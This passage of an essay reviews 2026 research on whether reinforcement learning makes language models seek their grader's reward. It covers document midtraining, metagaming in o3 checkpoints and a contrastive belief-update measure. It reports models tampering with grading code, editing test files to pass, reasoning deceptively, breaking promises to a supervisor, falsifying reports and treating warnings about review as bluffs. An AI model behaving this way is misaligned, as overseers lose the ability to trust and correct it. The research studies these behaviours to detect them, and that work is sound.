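A disposition is less worrying to alignment researchers if a little more training removes it, so Hu and colleagues gave their document-trained Haiku models more realistic training as assistants. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The most worrying effects of the "always hacks" documents were deception and attempts to tamper with the code that graded the model's work. Both fell to about their ordinary levels, except for a small increase in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1 to 1.5 percent, after a version of reinforcement learning. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every kind of training, though some were too small to be sure of.

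Supervised fine-tuning generally erased more than reinforcement learning did. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised training uses examples from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning also gives no signal to remove a disposition that does not affect the reward.

A disposition that no longer shows in a model's behavior may still affect what the model learns next. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues followed the documents with supervised training for helpfulness, and all their models then showed little reasoning about reward. They next trained the models by reinforcement on tasks that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more after this training, but those that had read the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Of these results, this one is the most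 troubling for Turner's argument, because supervised text had supplied a way of thinking that the model rarely used but that reinforcement could then strengthen.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a similar difference between the two kinds of later training. To make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals, they trained it on about 3,000 documents that linked concern for animal welfare with good results. The model scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for one trained on sample questions and answers, though the documents contained far more text, so this is not a clean comparison of formats. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 48 and 42 percent, and after 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7. In a related experiment, supervised training greatly reduced the effect of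 the documents, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that *Alignment Pretraining* found more durable effects, and suggest that the order of training matters, because the models there had not yet been trained as assistants when they were trained on the documents.

Results at a larger scale are less encouraging for installing a disposition this way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens). Midtraining is document training between pretraining and the later stages. One version of the model read stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, and another read about systems that behave badly. The second version did worse on questions close to the documents, but this effect usually disappeared after training in reasoning.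 In more realistic conversations, the two versions mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither set. The researchers suggest that either kind of document makes alignment more salient, which may help the model learn good behaviour later. If so, the documents' subject affected the model much more than the conduct they depicted.

The largest study of this question, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), tries to reduce the pretraining confound by using an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. Some documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained separate copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one kind or the other. Each copy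 then received ordinary instruction training, followed by 8,192 sample decisions. In every sample, the crew the charter required was also the cheapest, so the fine-tuning could not favour either motive. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter required a more expensive crew. The charter-trained model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

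These models were fine-tuned on the same decisions but generalised from them in opposite ways because of the text they had been trained on earlier. In Turner's pizza story, two people likewise take the same bite for different reasons and end up wanting different things. The finding, which comes from fully supervised training, supports his view that what is already in a network determines how it generalises.

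The effect was fragile, however. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2 percent, with cases in which the cheapest crew was the right answer and the charter pointed to a different one. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it could still recite it and still claimed to prefer rules to profit. Both motives predicted the other 98 percent of decisions equally well, so only the 164 exceptions could produce a gradient that distinguished between the motives. The exceptions also produced the largest gradients, because a model committed to the charter gives the cheapest crew a low probability whenever the two conflict. The reversed argument predicts this result, although here the gradients removed a disposition that supervised training had installed shortly before.

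Reinforcement could also weaken the effect. In a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, charter documents followed by supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous decisions raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a comparison model. When reinforcement without written reasoning replaced the fine-tuning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that could reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew. Finding the lowest price is much simpler than applying seven rules, so the model may have earned the reward through the simpler habit, leaving little reward to reinforce anything else. This result does not fit the experiments in which reinforcement preserved the effect of documents, but those experiments rewarded general helpfulness, whereas Baines and colleagues rewarded the very decisions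 on which the two motives competed.

In a further test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Models learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two rules with descriptions, so supervised training on a description did carry over to behaviour, but weakly.

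Dispositions seem to last longer when later training encourages the same behaviour. Anthropic reports that training a model on 41 million tokens of documents explaining its intended behaviour, then fine-tuning it on examples of that behaviour, worked better than fine-tuning alone at every scale from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Baines and colleagues likewise found that documents helped most when the later training was fully specified.

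The invented world removes only part of the confound. No model had read about this charter, but the charter is loosely egalitarian, and every large language model has read a great deal about fairness and profit. Baines and colleagues came closer to something new with "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which each line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". After reading the documents, models were fine-tuned on four of the language's unusual rules. They then followed four other rules less often than before the fine-tuning. But a rule about semicolons is not a motive, and all of these groups started from models whose pretraining text included people who want marks, money or praise.

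## Reward-seeking in models trained first to predict and then by reinforcement

Language models usually learn to predict human text before any reinforcement begins. This order challenges an assumption in Turner's argument that is separate from the premise that training reinforces only what already happened. The assumption is that while a network earns its early rewards, its computations are about the task and not about reward. That is reasonable for a network that starts from random weights, but a language model has already been trained on text about people and AI systems that work out what a grader wants.

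Turner acknowledged in his 2022 essay that pretraining would change the initial computations, but he had not yet tried to analyse how. In 2025 he added a note to the passage comparing thoughts about reward with thoughts about blue walls. He wrote that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would allow thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". He still considered the question an empirical one.

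### From reading about graders to thinking about them

The concession is consistent with the premise that training reinforces only what already happened, but the premise now counts against Turner's conclusion. Pretraining makes a model fairly likely to write something like "the tests probably check only the return value" when given a coding problem. During reinforcement, the model samples that thought in some of its attempts. If those attempts earn more reward than average, the policy gradient makes the thought more common, just as it would a thought about the code.

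The thought of reward can be quite rare at the start. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest model reasoned about reward in one response out of 200 before it read any of their documents. At that rate, about 8 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain such a response, or roughly 770 groups out of 10,000. If the thought occurred once in ten million responses, the expected number out of 10,000 would be about 0.02 groups, and there would almost certainly be no such response to reinforce.

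*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reaches a similar criterion by studying models that must learn to switch actions after their own failures in a simulated world. Whether reinforcement only sharpened what a model already did depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to contain a success with the new action. The result covers one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms, GRPO.

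Reinforcement learning strengthens a sampled thought, on average, only if attempts that include it earn more reward than those that don't. Suppose a model initially begins its reasoning by considering the grader 0.5 percent of the time and the task otherwise. Attempts that begin with the grader earn 0.6 on average, and the others earn 0.5. If the logits are free parameters and each step has size 1, the average policy gradient takes about 1,050 steps to make the two equally frequent. If the model instead starts out considering the grader one time in a million, this takes about 5 million steps. If both kinds of attempt earn 0.5, the average gradient is zero, however often the model considers the grader.

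Thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward when the grader's criteria differ from the task, and Christiano argued that they always differ a little. Such thinking can also help across code, essays and mathematics, whereas a rule about trash cans earns reward only where there are trash cans. Turner acknowledged in his essay that, with a broad curriculum, many different tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, while each task-specific computation would be reinforced only in its own context. He added that the same rewards also select for simply doing the rewarded activities. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* provides some evidence that reinforcement can combine its effects in this way, since success on any rule strengthened one shared mechanism for switching.

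*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews findings that reinforcement learning, across several algorithms and model sizes, concentrates a model's outputs on patterns learned in pretraining, so the behaviour it amplifies depends on the pretraining data.

Pretraining does not have to supply the whole strategy either. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on chains of elementary symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Reinforcement first strengthened the elementary steps and then combined them into shortcuts that each replaced several steps. In a second experiment, on simplifying logic circuits, the language model Qwen3-4B learned to find, within 16 attempts, compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. By analogy, reinforcement might be able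 to build a general strategy from scattered habits of thinking about examiners, tests and approval, though the study did not cover graders.

Written reasoning also narrows the difference between the premise about outputs and the premise about computations. In the pizza story, the thoughts that reward strengthens are hidden inside a head. A reasoning model's thoughts about its grader are partly tokens that it samples, so the policy gradient acts on them directly as outputs, and reward should strengthen them under either form of the premise.

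### Talk of rewards during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI alignment research blog, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya report growth of this kind in o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They studied checkpoints from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the answer is submitted.

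Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no alignment environments. The word "reward" was rare in its reasoning early on, but later it appeared more often and referred more often to something outside the story. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

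The model rarely succeeded at reward hacking in its training environments during this period, so the growth probably did not depend on successful cheating. Thinking about what the tests check can also help someone write an honest solution.

Once pretraining has made the thought available, the premise predicts a pattern that is rare at first and then grows. But the evidence that pretraining made the thought available is indirect. The cleanest test would apply the same reinforcement to a model that had never been trained on text about graders, and this study did not make that comparison. The experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closest, since reinforcement brought out much more reasoning about reward in models that had first been trained on documents about a reward-maximising AI.

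### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model can talk more about graders without being guided by them. A model that seeks its grader's reward and one that pursues what its developers intend will also behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They change what a model believes the grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

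Early attempts to change one belief at a time failed. In one, a model was first trained to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught from synthetic documents that European law requires list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote list comprehensions to please them. A model that serves users might likewise infer that users want whatever graders reward.

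The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of a model reads documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer explicit loops. A second copy reads documents in which the preferences are reversed. The measure is

(rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

A model's score is large and positive if it follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and roughly zero if it ignores both. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, split evenly between the authorities. The documents described what each authority prefers but never how an AI behaves, so the model had no examples of AI behavior to imitate. The researchers did the same for two other coding style choices, quotation marks and error handling. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional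 European law, which they expected to matter little.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning to build three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One aimed to please the grader, one users, and one OpenAI's leadership. To make the training data for each version, they instructed the model to serve that authority, kept the runs in which it did so, and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if the wish were its own. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. On tasks involving comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader sided with it over users by 81 percentage points.

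The version trained to please users was an exception on three other sets of tasks, where it slightly favoured the grader. The unmodified model already favoured the grader there, and the training had shifted it towards users on every set, so the method correctly identified the direction of the change. Højmark and colleagues caution that this small amount of fine-tuning probably instilled surface patterns, which may be easier to detect than a deep preference.

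### Grader preferences in o3 and in reward hackers

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from the same stretch of reinforcement learning. To test every pair of authorities, every style and both directions, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint. They measured coding style on 14 evaluations, 10 of which set the coding task within an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor.

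Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the three other authorities rose from the early to the late checkpoint. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and less consistent elsewhere. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the estimated probability that the tendency to side with the grader over users had increased was only 0.17.

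The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks are a trivial matter. The model needed a tool to finish its task, but to get access to it, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
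|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and raised the late checkpoint's odds nearly 70-fold. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same contrast between checkpoints.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so those documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about promises made honesty more salient, whatever the documents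 said the grader rewards. Both copies of the model read such text, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. The nonprofit Redwood Research supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned through reinforcement to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On list comprehensions, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in this version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in a reward-hacking version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so would not explain why the reward-hacking versions shifted further towards the grader's preferences about loops.

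The experiment cannot determine how much of the 33-point lean in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b came from pretraining and how much from OpenAI's later training.

### Recall, and models that recognise a test

A late checkpoint might side with the grader because it recalls the documents better. With the longest reasoning on the ten ethical tasks, about 11 percent of the late checkpoint's responses mentioned what it had learned from the documents, compared with 1 percent of the early checkpoint's. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled an authority's preference correctly, and the grader's influence still rose. But this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses on any of those ten tasks, so the check relies on few cases.

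When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents, they mentioned the grader's preferences almost exclusively. A model that thinks only of the grader's wishes is reward-seeking by the researchers' definition, because its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. But it has not weighed the grader's wishes against the leadership's and chosen the grader's. In at least one published transcript, though, the late checkpoint recalled both and still broke its promise.

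The researchers also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which would take far fewer resources. Both o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader, but the late one did not do so more consistently than the early one, which moved further in some versions. Models sometimes treated the stated conflict as a trap. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, sided with the grader by 19 and 40 points against two rivals when the user's message stated the preferences. When the researchers added a short line hinting at a hidden test, it sided slightly against the grader.

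Højmark and colleagues conclude that models distort the prompt-based measure when they recognise that they are being tested. This is plausible, but part of their argument is that the results contradict their expectation that reward-seeking grows with reinforcement, and whether it does is the question. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which would weaken its response to any prompt. The reward hackers are better evidence for the document method, because another organisation had trained them and its impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken up reward-seeking more than Kimi K2.5 matched the measurements.

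Learning from documents removes the obvious cue, but some models may still suspect the information was planted. In one of about 80,000 scanned responses, a model considered that the implanted information might be a red herring, and the scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. The trend over training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

### What kind of target the grader is

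These results count against Turner's forecast that reward would not become a trained system's main target, but they do not refute it. The late checkpoint preferred the grader to three rivals, and Højmark and colleagues point out that some authority they did not test might influence the model more. The results also fit Turner's account of how training works, because the model could already produce thoughts about graders, and these became more common after it sampled them.

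Turner has also argued, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, that gaming a task's specification is different from pursuing the reward signal. In the comments, one reader doubted that a model in a well-built training pipeline would ever stumble on a way to tamper with the signal. If that reader is right, the premise that training reinforces only what already happened still gives some protection against a motive to seize the reward register, because reinforcement can't strengthen tampering that a model has learned about in pretraining but never done. The premise gives less protection against a motive to satisfy the grader, which takes no tampering and which a model can practise in nearly every episode.

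Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choice between the reward and the task, and a simpler test comes close to offering that choice. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the user asks for an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd one earns the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning, and it sometimes treated the warning about review as a bluff.

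*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes the flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes, which are habits that were rewarded in training and persist where they no longer serve any purpose. Suppose the left of two levers always gives the reward during training. A model with a reflex keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right lever, whereas a model that pursues reward switches once it learns of the change. The contrastive experiments test for this difference, and the late checkpoint and the reward hackers changed their behaviour when their beliefs changed. The paper accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but maintains that many of their annoying habits in everyday use look like reflexes. One model can both pursue reward and have reflexes, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of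 situations.

A motive also has to be an internal computation. The best evidence of such a computation comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which Højmark and colleagues review. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was evidently helping to produce the rewarded behaviour.

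None of this shows why a model wants the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from being trained away, and the contrastive measure gives the same result in both cases. In the discussion of the toy environment, the post's author said of the late o3 checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is". One commenter disagreed, arguing that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such blatant gaming because it reveals misalignment. The author replied that OpenAI had not yet trained this checkpoint to seem aligned, so it had little reason to expect gaming to have bad consequences for it.

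Seeking a grader's approval also differs from seeking a low pretraining loss. Reinforcement on coding tasks does not score how well a model predicts human text, so a thought about lowering that loss would receive no more reward than average unless it happened to improve the code, and the average policy gradient would not change how likely the thought was. A desire for low loss would also be hard to detect with the contrastive method. Two copies of a model can hold opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards and still agree about what the user asked for. But believing that "pond" will bring a low loss is the same as believing that "pond" comes next, so a model that only reports its beliefs would change its predictions in exactly the same way as one that wants low loss.
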